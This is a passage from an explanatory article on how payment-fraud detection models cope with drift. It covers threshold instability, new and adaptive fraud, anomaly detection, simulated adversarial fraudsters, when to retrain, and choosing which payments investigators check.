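Both eBay studies compare systems at the same recall, which is a fair way to compare how well they rank payments. But eBay could find the threshold that gives that recall in April only after the chargebacks had arrived, months too late to use it.

If a shop instead keeps a threshold chosen from old payments, recall, precision and the decline rate can all move. The two-stream agent's results over the four months give an idea of what is at stake. For every $100 of fraud attempted, these are the genuine purchases it would block at different levels of recall:

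| Recall | Precision | Genuine purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 61.83% | $44 |
| 80% | 55.15% | $65 |
| 90% | 35.92% | $161 |

If scores drifted upwards and a fixed threshold began to catch 90% of fraud instead of 80%, the agent would decline about two and a half times as many dollars in genuine payments. Downward drift would mean fewer declines for customers but larger fraud losses for eBay.

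The published figures don't reveal the decline rate even at a fixed recall. Rearranging the earlier odds rule shows that it also depends on how common fraud is:

decline rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (fraud : genuine among all payments)

Qu and colleagues keep eBay's fraud rates confidential. If fraud made up 0.5% of the money in both April and May, the dollar-weighted decline rate at 80% recall rose from about 0.25% to 1.7% for the production model and from about 0.24% to 1.4% for the two-stream agent. If fraud became rarer in May, both increases were smaller.

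Resetting a threshold on the test data can also hide instability completely. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), a study of attack detection in networks with simulated drift, reports results with both the original threshold and a new one. The new threshold always flags the top 5% of scores in the drifted legitimate data, so the false-positive rate returns to 5% "by construction". That figure does not show how far the rate had moved before the reset.

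A shop can similarly reset its threshold to keep its block rate constant, since counting blocked payments requires no fraud labels. But this doesn't hold recall or the decline rate constant. If fraud doubled while the block rate stayed the same, the detector would have to miss more fraud, block fewer genuine customers, or both. Feature drift also doesn't reliably show when to reset the threshold. In the Bitcoin data that Maganti studied, its correlation with F1 across the 15 test periods was only −0.23.

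A more informative test would set each system's thresholds on the March payments, keep them from April to July, and report recall, precision and the decline rate for every month. The Mastercard experiment at least fixed its classifiers' thresholds before testing. Qu and colleagues chose eBay's setting with hindsight, but they used it for all four months, so a monthly breakdown at that setting would still show how much these measures changed.

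## What happens when a new type of fraud appears or fraudsters adapt to the detector?

A classifier learns what past fraud looked like, so it can give a new type of fraud a very low fraud score even when the payments look nothing like normal shopping.

Suppose that a bank's classifier uses only two features: the amount A in dollars, and n, the number of payments on the card in the past hour. In the training data, thieves made single expensive purchases, while some genuine customers made several small payments within an hour. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, might then learn this formula for the logarithm of the odds of fraud:

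log-odds = −7 + 0.01 × A − 0.2 × n

| Payment | Amount | Payments in the past hour | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud of the known type | $800 | 1 | 69% |
| Ordinary purchase | $60 | 1 | 0.14% |
| Fraud of a new type | $1 | 20 | 0.002% |

In the last row, a thief charges $1 to a stolen card every three minutes. The training data contain nothing like this, yet the payment's fraud score is about 80 times lower than the ordinary purchase's, because the formula lowers the estimated probability of fraud with each additional payment. A decision tree that had learned to use only the amount would score the $1 payment the same as any other small purchase. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model learned from thousands of similar genuine payments or from none.

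*FRAUDGUESS* (Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos, 2025) describes a similar real case. In card data from an unnamed financial institution, the researchers found a card with 66 payments to one small merchant in one day, mostly of $0.99 and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered these payments legitimate and confirmed the fraud only after the researchers alerted it.

### Payments that victims make themselves

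Counting payments is enough to make the card with 66 of them stand out. Other new frauds look like ordinary customer behaviour, especially when a criminal tricks the account holder into paying. In an example conversation in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a bank's customer has bought about $500 of gift cards because someone posing as a utility company threatened to cut off the power. The real customer made the payment, so checks for a stolen card would find nothing wrong.

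The limit on any detector here follows from the odds of fraud for a payment with features x:

odds of fraud given x = (fraud : genuine among all payments) × p(x | fraud) / p(x | genuine)

If victims' payments have the same features as other customers' payments, the last fraction is 1. The correct score is then the prevalence of this fraud, whatever model the bank uses. An anomaly detector fails for the same reason. The bank needs other information, such as details about the recipient, or it has to ask the customer.

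*PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, and gives its classifier data about the receiving account, such as its age and earlier fraud reports. About 40% of the simulated victims' transfers went to a recipient with an existing fraud marker. This rate would make the marker very useful, but the paper notes that no public figure supports it.

The classifier also has to learn to use such data. Only 0.0056% of the simulated training payments were fraudulent. In six of ten runs, an automatic stopping rule ended training after ten of the planned 200 rounds, before the model had learned the features that identify victims' transfers.

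### The cost of anomaly detection

An anomaly detector scores how unusual a payment is, so it needs no examples of the fraud it is meant to detect. The Isolation Forest described earlier is one kind, and the autoencoder is another. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a payment's features and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs common patterns best, as the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Autoencoders and anomaly detection* explains, so a large reconstruction error marks a payment as unusual.

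But most unusual payments are genuine. In an experiment in *AIBL* (2026), an anomaly detector called a one-class support vector machine raised 29 false alarms among 4,900 genuine card payments, or 0.6%. If it had also caught all 100 frauds in the test sample, its precision would have been 78%. At the same false-alarm rate, its precision could not have exceeded about 23% on the full dataset, where fraud made up only 0.172% of payments, compared with 2% in the sample.

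At the same false-alarm rate, the 185,000 payments a day in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data would produce about 1,100 false alarms, but their investigators could check only 100 cards. The experiment also used fraud labels to choose the threshold, and a bank has no labels for a type of fraud it has never seen.

Which anomaly detector works best varies widely between datasets. Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *SilIF*, compared several on the IEEE-CIS payments and on simulated card payments:

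| Method | PR-AUC, IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC, simulated payments |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | about 0.035 | about 0.005 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.126 | 0.014 |
| Histograms of each feature | 0.074 | about 0.348 |

The histogram method was one of the worst on the real payments and the best on the simulated ones, although its simulated result comes from a sample of 100,000 payments. A bank that has seen no examples of a new fraud can't know which method will work best on it. All these scores are far below the 0.510 that Uddin's XGBoost reached on later IEEE-CIS payments, but the comparison is rough because Gopalakrishnan's detectors used only six features and had no separate test period.

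The choice of features can matter as much as the method. Cordeiro and colleagues compared an Isolation Forest that used five features with an XGBoost model that used more than 400. Of the 100 payments each model ranked as riskiest, 86% were fraudulent for the Isolation Forest and 71% for XGBoost. Of the riskiest 1,000, the shares were 48% and 71%. An anomaly detector may be precise enough to produce a short list for investigators to check by hand, but not to decline payments automatically. The test covered only known fraud, and the researchers had used fraud labels to choose the five features.

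To look for new fraud, Cordeiro and colleagues described each card by four numbers: its number of payments, number of distinct amounts, number of distinct intervals between payments, and median amount. They plotted these in pairs, and a person circled the cards that stood out. Besides the 66-payment card, they found one with 65 small, round payments about 15 seconds apart, which the institution's experts considered highly suspicious. Another had made 16 payments about a second apart, and the experts couldn't decide whether these were fraud. The paper does not report what share of the circled cards were legitimate. The method also needs many payments from a card before a pattern appears, so it cannot stop the first few.

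An anomaly detector can still miss fraud that is unusual only in how several records fit together. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) planted different kinds of irregular entries in company accounts. The kinds that were irregular only in relation to other entries almost never appeared among the 1,000 entries that any unsupervised detector ranked most suspicious. A classifier trained on labels also missed one of these kinds, so the likely cause is that the models examined one entry at a time. Thieves who spread their payments over many stolen cards could go unnoticed for the same reason.

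### Adding anomaly scores to a classifier

Researchers have long tried to combine outlier detection with supervised learning. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2019) calculated outlier scores for real card payments at several levels of detail and combined them with a supervised classifier, which made detection more accurate. The level of detail matters because a $300 purchase can be normal among all customers but very unusual for one cardholder.

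Whether an outlier score helps against a new fraud depends on what the classifier learned from the old ones. The two-feature example could include an outlier score u that runs from 0 for a typical payment to 5 for an extreme one. If known frauds were usually outliers, training might give u a weight of 2. With the other weights unchanged, the $1 payment with u = 5 would score 27%, and a bank with a 20% threshold would decline it. If known frauds looked fairly ordinary, the weight might be 0.5, and the same payment would score only 0.02%.

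A rise in overall accuracy does not prove that a hybrid finds new fraud, since most of the test frauds may be of familiar types. It also does not guarantee the lowest losses. When Hajek, Abedin and Sivarajah (2022) compared methods on mobile payments, a hybrid of several outlier detectors and XGBoost did best on standard measures, but XGBoost alone, trained on a reduced number of genuine payments, saved the most money.

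### An agent rewarded for novelty

In *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to look for both known and unknown types of anomaly. They had no payment data, so they used records of network attacks, thyroid disease, human movement and forest types. In the main tests, the agent learned from 60 labelled anomalies of a single type and a large unlabelled set, 2% of which were anomalies of various types.

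The agent is a deep Q-network that marks each record as normal or anomalous. It gains 1 point for flagging a labelled anomaly and loses 1 for missing one or for flagging an unlabelled record. It also receives a novelty bonus between 0 and 1, which an Isolation Forest calculates from the network's internal representation of the record.

The bonus is the same whether or not the agent flags the record, so it can't directly teach the agent to flag unusual records. It can do so only because the agent's decision affects which record comes next. Half the time, the next record is a labelled anomaly. Otherwise, it comes from a random sample of 1,000 unlabelled records. If the agent flagged the current record, the next one is the most similar record in the sample, and if it didn't, the least similar. An agent that flags an unusual record is therefore likely to see more like it and collect more bonuses.

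Across 13 tests, the agent's average PR-AUC was 0.690, compared with 0.641 for the best competing method and 0.355 for an Isolation Forest. Without the novelty bonus, the average was 0.686, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers also replaced the selection of records with random sampling, the average fell to 0.469, so most of the benefit came from showing the agent useful examples.

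In seven of the tests, the researchers used the same network data and changed only which type of attack had labels. PR-AUC on the shared test set ranged from 0.438 to 0.768, so labels for some attacks helped much more than labels for others. With six of the seven types labelled, PR-AUC ranged from 0.826 to 0.853.

The "unknown" attacks were already in the training data, but without labels. For a bank, this resembles a fraud that has started but no cardholder has reported yet. This is an easier problem than a fraud that begins after training.

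### Withholding a type from training

A stricter test removes every example of one type of fraud from the training data and measures how well the model detects that type. Public card datasets such as IEEE-CIS make this difficult because they label payments only as fraudulent or genuine. Real outbreaks of a new fraud are also hard to repeat under controlled conditions. The closest experiments use other kinds of data.

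*ORACLE* (2026) is designed to recognise scams early from how people use their phone apps. Its developers removed three scam types from training: fake customer service for online shopping or deliveries, fake shops and services, and fake sales within games. They set the alert threshold using the remaining types and left it unchanged. On the withheld types, two measures of successful detection fell from 64.2% to 48.7% and from 75.5% to 52.6%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 13.9% to 22.4%. Part of the loss may be because these three types are hard to detect anyway.

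The developers then used a fifth of the withheld cases to update the system's stored memory and skills, without retraining the underlying model. The system recovered part of its performance when tested on the other four fifths. Such an update helps only after someone has identified the first cases of the new scam, so the label delay still matters.

In network security, *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise found that supervised classifiers did much worse on classes of attack missing from their training data. The paper's method also learns from labelled attacks, but it beat both the classifiers and the anomaly detectors tested on these unseen classes. Models that learn from labels therefore don't always miss new attacks.

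Some researchers simulate new attacks by altering known ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) points out that several such studies never check whether the altered attacks behave like new ones. The same caution applies to *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method learns the strategies behind real fraud at the payment company Ant International and generates more fraudulent sequences for training the detector. The method outperformed other ways of generating fraud and proved useful in the live payment system. Such training could prepare a detector for variations on observed fraud, but the generator has no examples to learn from when criminals invent a different scheme.

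### Drift that the detector causes

Many changes in fraud are responses to the detector. If the bank uses the two-feature classifier described earlier and declines every payment that scores above 20%, a card with one payment in the past hour will be declined for any purchase above about $580. A thief whose $800 purchases keep failing can try $500 instead, which scores only 10%.

If many thieves switch to $500 purchases, those purchases become riskier while their score stays the same. This is concept drift caused by the bank's own threshold. Retraining raises the scores of $500 purchases, but then the bank declines more genuine customers who spend that much, and there are usually more of them than customers who spend $800. The decline rate can therefore rise even if the bank keeps up with the thieves.

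Thieves' adaptation also complicates tests on past payments. The recorded frauds come from thieves who faced the old detector and had time to find its weaknesses. A new detector with different weaknesses may look better on these records than it will after thieves have adapted to it. This could explain some of the eBay agents' lead over the production model.

Simulated data can have a similar flaw. *Synthesizing Credit Card Transactions* (2019) notes that its program generates fraud without accounting for how soon a detector would catch it. In reality, the bank would block the card after detecting the fraud, and the remaining frauds would never happen.

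### Simulated thieves that learn

*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) studies how fraudsters respond to a detector by making the fraudster the reinforcement-learning agent. The simulated fraudster pays $50 for a stolen card and can then make up to five payments, each small or large. A successful small payment earns $5 and a successful large one earns $50. Once a payment is declined, the fraudster can no longer use that card.

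The bank's classifier was a logistic regression with three features: the number of small payments so far, the number of large payments so far, and the size of the current payment. The researchers trained it on real card payments from a large financial institution. It was a weak detector, with a ROC-AUC of 0.64.

The thief learned over 200 stolen cards. In some trials the bank never changed its threshold, and in others it picked a new one at random after every 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards. It did not retrain the classifier. Mead and colleagues compared the thief's earnings with the most that a thief could have earned at the current threshold:

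share captured = (earnings + $50) / (highest possible earnings + $50)

For example, a thief who earned $50 when $125 was possible captured 57%. With a fixed threshold, the thief soon found the best strategy and kept using it. Changing the threshold every 64 cards lowered the share captured, and changing it every 32 or 16 cards lowered it further. More frequent changes added little benefit.

The amount stolen can rise even as the share captured falls, because a laxer threshold may give the thief a smaller share of a much larger possible sum. The experiment also left out the effect on customers. The defence works by making the operating point unpredictable, and each random change of threshold would alter the decline rate, so customers and investigators would face that unpredictability too.

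The simulated thief was probably slow to adapt as well. It estimated an action's value by averaging all past results, weighting old and new equally, so it kept relying on experience from thresholds that no longer applied. Mead and colleagues suggest testing faster learning methods. They also cite a 2017 study by Zeager and colleagues in which classifiers retrained against a simulated adversary outperformed a classifier that never changed.

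*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a more capable attacker, who understands in general how fraud detectors work but doesn't know the trained model's parameters or the cardholder's payment history. The attacker controls some features of a payment, such as the amount, and has a limited supply of cards, which the bank may block. Investigators look only at the few most suspicious payments, so a fraudulent payment only has to get past the automatic checks.

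In most tests, on both real and simulated data, the learning attacker got more frauds past the detector as it gained experience. Neural networks were generally easier to deceive than random forests. On one simulated dataset, the two kinds of model had almost the same recall on ordinary test frauds, so a standard test would not have revealed this difference. As a possible defence, Lunghi and colleagues are studying classifiers that rely mainly on features an attacker can't control or observe.

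The researchers stress that their attack is no immediate threat to real systems. Their simulations left out features with fixed categories, limits on how often someone can pay, and delays before the attacker learns the result. They also simplified the detectors and balanced the data so that fraud was as common as genuine payments.

### From simulated to real fraudsters

A bank can use a simulated thief to find weaknesses before criminals do, or to compare how well two detectors withstand the same attack. If a simulated thief using a simple learning method can beat the detector under realistic restrictions, a person may manage it too. Its failure is weaker evidence that the detector is secure, because a better method or a different choice of actions might still succeed.

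The designers also fix the possible actions in advance. Mead's simulated thief could choose only between small and large payments, so it could not try persuading a cardholder to make the payment. This kind of simulation can reveal gaps in how a detector handles the features it already uses, but it can't predict which new type of fraud people will invent.

The simulation also can't establish how quickly real fraudsters learn. A gang that shares its results might use two hundred stolen cards in a day, while someone working alone might take years. Real fraudsters may also be less calculating than the simulated ones. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most don't consider a cardholder's usual spending before first using a stolen card. Some of the changes fraudsters make have little to do with the detector. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* found that scammers adapt their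 stories to seasonal events.

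## When should a fraud model be retrained?

Retraining replaces a deployed fraud model with one that has learned from newer payments. It is the usual response to drift, but staff have to collect labels, test the new model and get it approved, and the new model can make errors that the old one didn't. The benefit can also be modest, as it was for Ozechi's models on the IEEE-CIS payments. A bank therefore has to decide when retraining is worthwhile and which payments the new model should learn from.

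### Schedules, error thresholds and drift alarms

The simplest rule is to retrain on a schedule, such as every Sunday night. This requires no monitoring, but the bank retrains whether or not anything has changed.

A bank that uses an error threshold retrains its model when recent performance falls below a limit. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk-management system for online shopping that starts retraining when its seven-day average performance drops by 5%. *ChequeMark* (2026) proposes a similar rule for deposit fraud, based on a 5% drop in the 30-day average PR-AUC. Staff would first approve the retraining, and the new model would then learn from 12 months of labelled data.

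Ordinary variation can exceed limits this tight. Uddin's XGBoost model lost 17% of its PR-AUC from one block of IEEE-CIS payments to the next, then regained it within two blocks without retraining. If a bank had retrained at the low point, the new model would have seemed to cause the recovery.

A drift alarm goes off when there is statistical evidence that the payments or the model's errors have changed. *ChequeMark* also proposes an alarm for any statistically significant shift in an important feature. A large bank handles millions of payments, so it would probably get this alarm constantly.

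### How ADWIN compares old and new errors

ADWIN, short for "adaptive sliding window", is a widely used drift alarm that Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. When it monitors a model's errors, it records a 1 for each wrong decision and a 0 for each correct one. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, describes the procedure:

1. Add the newest result to the window of recent results.
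2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying many different split points.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts at each split.
4. If a difference is too large to be chance, raise an alarm and drop the oldest results. Otherwise, let the window grow.

The limit for the difference usually comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray by chance. For one comparison between n₀ older and n₁ newer results, with an accepted false-alarm probability of δ, it gives:

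limit = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(2/δ))

If δ is 0.002, the limit is about 17 percentage points when each part has 250 results and about 5 points when each has 2,500. ADWIN's actual limit is higher because it makes many comparisons. According to MOA, this test causes few false alarms but detects changes slowly, and other tests may work better in practice.

The test is especially slow for fraud. If a detector that catches 140 frauds in 100,000 payments suddenly caught none, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.14 percentage points. To detect that rise, the test would need about 3.5 million payments on each side of the change, or 19 days' worth per side at 185,000 a day.

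### Recent payments or the whole history?

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes two ways to choose training data. A sliding window contains only the newest data, while full-history retraining uses everything collected so far.

The online shop whose thieves switch from laptops to gift cards shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose that the thieves switch overnight on June 1, after at least a year of months like March. The shop retrains at the end of June and has correct labels for every order. It still declines orders that score above 20%. If July is like June, these are the results:

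| Training data | Laptop score | Gift card score | Frauds caught in July | Genuine customers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 5% | 70% | 140 of 150 | 60 |
| Last 2 months | 37.5% | 37.5% | 150 of 150 | 250 |
| Last 12 months | 65% | 10% | 10 of 150 | 190 |

Retraining on 12 months of data achieves nothing, because the 11 older months outweigh the new one. A model retrained on only the new month adapts, but it no longer detects laptop fraud.

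A drift alarm isn't enough to decide when to retrain a fraud model. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that such alarms don't show how much new data reliable retraining needs. Right after a change, the bank has few examples of the new fraud, and label delay makes it wait longer for more.

Keeping the full history may not be possible either. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* that European data-protection law limits how long companies can store payment data. One month of the card payments they studied also takes up tens of gigabytes of memory.

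### Comparing the rules

Dasari compared three rules for when to retrain a model (a schedule, an error threshold and ADWIN) in 3,933 simulated runs, including some with no retraining. In each run, records arrived one at a time. The model made a prediction and immediately received the correct answer, and the rule then determined whether to retrain it.

Each rule was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per run. A new model took effect only after a delay of 3 to 2,050 records for training and deployment. The old model stayed in use during the delay, and no other retraining could start.

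The simulated data had 10,000 records, with a change halfway through. The change was sudden, gradual over 1,000 records, or recurring, with the old and new patterns alternating every 1,000 records. Dasari also used real data on network attacks and loan defaults, in runs of 50,000 records. The model was always a linear classifier.

When the model was frozen between retrainings, its average accuracy after the change was as follows:

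| Rule | Simulated data | Network attacks | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Error threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| ADWIN | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| No retraining | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

On the simulated data, the schedule did best after sudden and gradual changes. After a gradual change, accuracy was 71.2% with the schedule, 61.4% with the error threshold and 55.2% with ADWIN. When the patterns alternated, the error threshold did best (60.1%, compared with 56.0% for the schedule), but this difference could be due to chance.

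In runs where the model also made an incremental update after every record, the choice of retraining rule hardly mattered. On the simulated data, accuracy was 77.1% or 77.2% with each of the three rules and 77.4% with no retraining. Across all three datasets, none of 54 comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, which for Dasari had to exceed two percentage points.

Incremental updates may not work as well for fraud, because a bank's labels arrive weeks late. Dasari did not test label delay but expects it to make the error threshold and ADWIN perform worse. The results may also differ for nonlinear models.

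Dasari's main results include no payment data because the IEEE-CIS dataset failed the study's screening. Dasari also added artificial changes to the real datasets. These may have been harsher than ordinary drift in payments, since the unchanged model was 28.7% accurate on network attacks, which is worse than a coin toss.

### Why the triggers failed

On the simulated data, the error threshold triggered retraining when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong. The error rate before the change was about 24%. With 200 predictions, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so chance alone would put the measured rate above 27% about one time in seven.

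As a result, when delays were short, this rule used its whole budget before the change. Longer delays helped by blocking some of the false triggers. Under sudden change, accuracy rose from 49.3% with short delays to 71.7% with long ones, slightly above the schedule's average of 70.3%. The schedule's lead therefore seems to come largely from this rule's oversensitive threshold and a budget that never refills. A bank might do as well with an error threshold as with a schedule if it set a higher limit or a minimum wait between retrainings.

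ADWIN had the opposite problem on the simulated data and missed most gradual changes. Its window held 500 results, so by the formula above, the error rates in the window's two parts had to differ by at least 17 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change. A gradual change that raised the error rate from 24% to 50% over 1,000 records would make them differ by only about 6.5 points. With a frozen model, ADWIN used 30% of its budget under gradual change.

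However, ADWIN was also the alarm that wasted its budget in 51 of 54 settings on the IEEE-CIS payments. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes the errors volatile. Rarity alone does not explain it, because Hoeffding's inequality also holds for rare errors if they are independent and occur at a constant rate. But payment errors often come in bursts, for example when a thief uses the same card several times, and the fraud rate also varied over time. Some of the alarms may have detected real changes that did not require retraining.

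### When retraining takes longer than the interval

A retraining schedule can also fail if retraining takes too long. For example, a bank that can prepare only one model at a time cannot retrain every 7 days if training, checking and deploying each model takes 8 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Retraining starts |
| 7 | The next retraining is due, but the bank has to skip it |
| 8 | The new model goes live |
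| 14 | Retraining starts again |
| 21 | The bank skips another retraining |
| 22 | The next model goes live |

The bank therefore retrains every 14 days, or 26 times a year instead of 52. Each model's training data are 8 days old when it goes live and 22 days old when the bank replaces it, an average of 15 days. If the process took 6 days instead of 8, the bank could retrain weekly and the average would be 9.5 days. Label delay adds to these figures. Even without shortening the process, the bank could retrain about 46 times a year by scheduling retraining every 8 days.

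Dasari's runs also missed retrainings when the schedule called for one every 500 records but each took 520 records to finish. Only about 10 of the 20 planned retrainings took place. Long delays reduced the schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point under sudden or gradual change, but by 4.9 points when the patterns alternated.

### Weighing costs under uncertainty

None of these rules accounts for the cost of retraining. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) argues that no drift threshold suits every system, and that the costs of retraining and of prediction errors should determine each system's threshold. For example, if retraining costs $20,000 and would prevent $200,000 in losses after a real shift, it is worthwhile on average once the probability of a real shift exceeds 10%.

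Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat each decision as a choice between two uncertain future costs. If a model makes N predictions per period, each error costs e and each retraining costs c, then:

total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of error rates over all periods)

Suppose a bank handles N = 100,000 payments a month, an average error costs e = $50, and retraining costs c = $20,000. Then α = c / (e × N) = 0.004. If retraining lowers the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, it saves $5,000 a month and pays for itself after four months.

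The bank doesn't know future error rates, so the method forecasts them with a simple regression on the performance of earlier models. The regression uses when each model was trained, when it was tested and how much the data had shifted. The forecasts give a range of possible costs for retraining and another for keeping the current model. The method chooses the option with the lower 95th-percentile cost, which reduces the risk of an unexpectedly high cost.

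On electricity price data, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and almost never when it was high, while ADWIN retrained about once in both cases. With the low retraining cost, the total cost was 2.24 for the method, 2.47 for ADWIN and 1.93 for the best possible decisions, made with knowledge of the future. With the high retraining cost, the totals were 2.69, 3.27 and 2.68.

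Regol and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets, none of which contained payments, and it had the lowest average cost on six. On the dataset most like fraud detection, fake-review detection, its cost score was only slightly lower, at 0.1293 compared with 0.1294 for an earlier cost-based method and 0.1298 for ADWIN. All errors also counted equally in the experiments, whereas a missed fraud usually costs a bank more than a wrongful decline.

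### Aiming for steady performance

A bank may want a model's performance to be steady as well as good on average. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) measured both for XGBoost models predicting defaults on 1.35 million loans. They trained the first model on loans from before 2010 and tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018. They defined volatility as the average yearly change in ROC-AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, counting rises and falls alike.

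One policy updated the model only when features had drifted. After moderate drift, it recalibrated the model if the model's probabilities had become inaccurate. Recalibration corrects the probabilities but leaves the ranking of loans almost unchanged. After severe drift, the policy retrained the model.

| Policy | Updates over nine years | Average ROC-AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility |
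|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Yearly recalibration | 9 recalibrations | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Yearly retraining | 9 retrainings | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Updates after drift | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration partly fitted random variation in a single year's data.

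Updating after drift achieved most of the gain in ROC-AUC with far fewer updates. The evidence that it was also the steadiest policy is weak. Rahman and Tabassum chose its drift limits using the same nine years on which they tested it. With slightly different limits and one fewer recalibration, its volatility was 0.035, higher than with no updates. The confidence intervals for all four policies overlap. When they counted only the years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining was steadier.

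These results may not carry over to payment fraud. Yearly tests can't show how well a model detects fraud when thieves change their methods within weeks, and borrowers don't usually probe a lender's model for weaknesses as fraudsters do.

### What a new model can disturb

Retraining can make decline rates jump, because a new model may give the same payments different scores. Feedzai (2026), a fraud-detection company, gives the example of a 0.90 threshold that flags 1% of payments with the old model and 5% with the new one. At a bank with 100,000 payments a day, alerts would rise from 1,000 to 5,000. The flagged share could instead fall to 0.1%, letting much more fraud through. According to Feedzai, some companies keep using worse models to avoid resetting their thresholds.

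The problem is harder to solve when one provider supplies scores to many banks. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) explains that each bank sets its own thresholds in its own systems, so the provider can't simply change them when it updates the model.

After retraining, a bank can run the old and new models on the same recent payments and set the new model's threshold so that it flags the same share as the old one. This keeps the number of alerts steady at first, but the new model may still decline different customers.

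The reasons for declining payments can change too, even if overall performance doesn't. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud model that, after retraining, starts to rely on a feature associated with a legally protected characteristic. The model still catches about as much fraud, so a test of overall performance would not reveal the problem.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) measured how explanations changed from month to month on simulated card payments. It used SHAP, which calculates how much each feature contributed to a score, and measured the distance between the features' average importance in consecutive months. A distance of 0 means no change.

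| Payments | Model left unchanged | Model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Fraudulent payments | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |

Explanations changed more with monthly retraining in all three groups. Wu gives no margins of error, and some of the change may reflect useful learning. But investigators who rely on these explanations would have to get used to new ones more often.

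A retrained model may also get worse at recognising older fraud. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) warns that money launderers could return to an old method once a model has forgotten it. In the shop example, the model trained only on June's orders would catch 10 of 150 frauds if the thieves went back to laptops. A test on recent orders would not reveal this weakness, so the shop would also need to test new models on older fraud.

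Worldline, the payment company that worked with Lebichot and colleagues, prioritizes precision among the 100 riskiest payments. If two models are about equally precise, it prefers the one that forgets less.

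## What would a model that learns continuously from payments need to stay stable?

At the end of their paper, Vimal and Wadhwa suggest that "with some modifications" their Mastercard agent could learn from streaming data and no longer need retraining. They don't describe the modifications, but their training method shows what is missing.

The agent receives a reward immediately after each decision, based on whether the payment was fraudulent. In live use, the bank finds out weeks later for approved payments and usually never for declined ones. Guessing the missing labels can make things worse. If the bank counted every declined payment as fraud, declining would always earn the full reward, so the agent's best policy would be to decline everything.

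The agent's memory is also too small. It holds 75,000 payments, which covers about three weeks of the IEEE-CIS data but less than two hours at a bank with a million payments a day. Almost every payment would drop out of memory before a chargeback could arrive. Such a bank would need a memory of 120 million payments to cover Visa's 120-day limit for fraud disputes.

Random exploration on live payments would drive away some of the bank's customers. At the end of training, the agent still made 1% of its choices at random. Half of those choices would be declines, so at that rate the agent would turn away about 0.5% of genuine payments for no reason.

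### Choosing which payments to investigate

In active learning, a model selects the examples that people label. Investigators who check only the riskiest payments stop the most fraud of known types, but they may never look at a new type that the model scores as safe. If they also spend time checking other payments, they catch less fraud today but may find new types.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, compared ways to make this choice on 12 million card payments from 60 days. Their procedure for each day was:

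1. Train a random forest on the labels collected so far and score the day's payments.
2. Have investigators check the 100 riskiest payments, or the 95 riskiest and five others chosen for exploration.
3. In some versions, also add 1,000 unchecked payments to the training data and label them as genuine.

The five exploratory payments were chosen at random, for being statistically unusual, or for having an uncertain score (near 0.5). None of these methods alone improved precision among the 100 riskiest payments, and choosing random or unusual payments made it significantly worse.

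Fraud is so rare that five checks a day reveal very little. In a 15-day sample, only 0.35% of the cards with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent. At that rate, five checks a day for 60 days would find about one fraud.

Labelling 1,000 random payments as genuine without checking them worked better and improved precision by 5.84%. Only about two of the 1,000 would be fraudulent, and the rest give the model examples of ordinary payments, which are rare among the investigators' alerts. Copying genuine payments that were already in the training data did not improve precision. In a second test, Carcillo and colleagues counted fraudulent cards instead of payments and used Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' combination of fast and delayed labels. The best version improved precision by 3.21%, and exploration again did not help.

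Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, argue that exploration is essential. They treat the choice of payments as a contextual bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options, using what it knows about each, and learns the outcome only of the option it picked. Their method works as follows:

1. A decision tree groups payments by expected reward. The reward for investigating a payment is its amount if it is fraudulent and zero otherwise.
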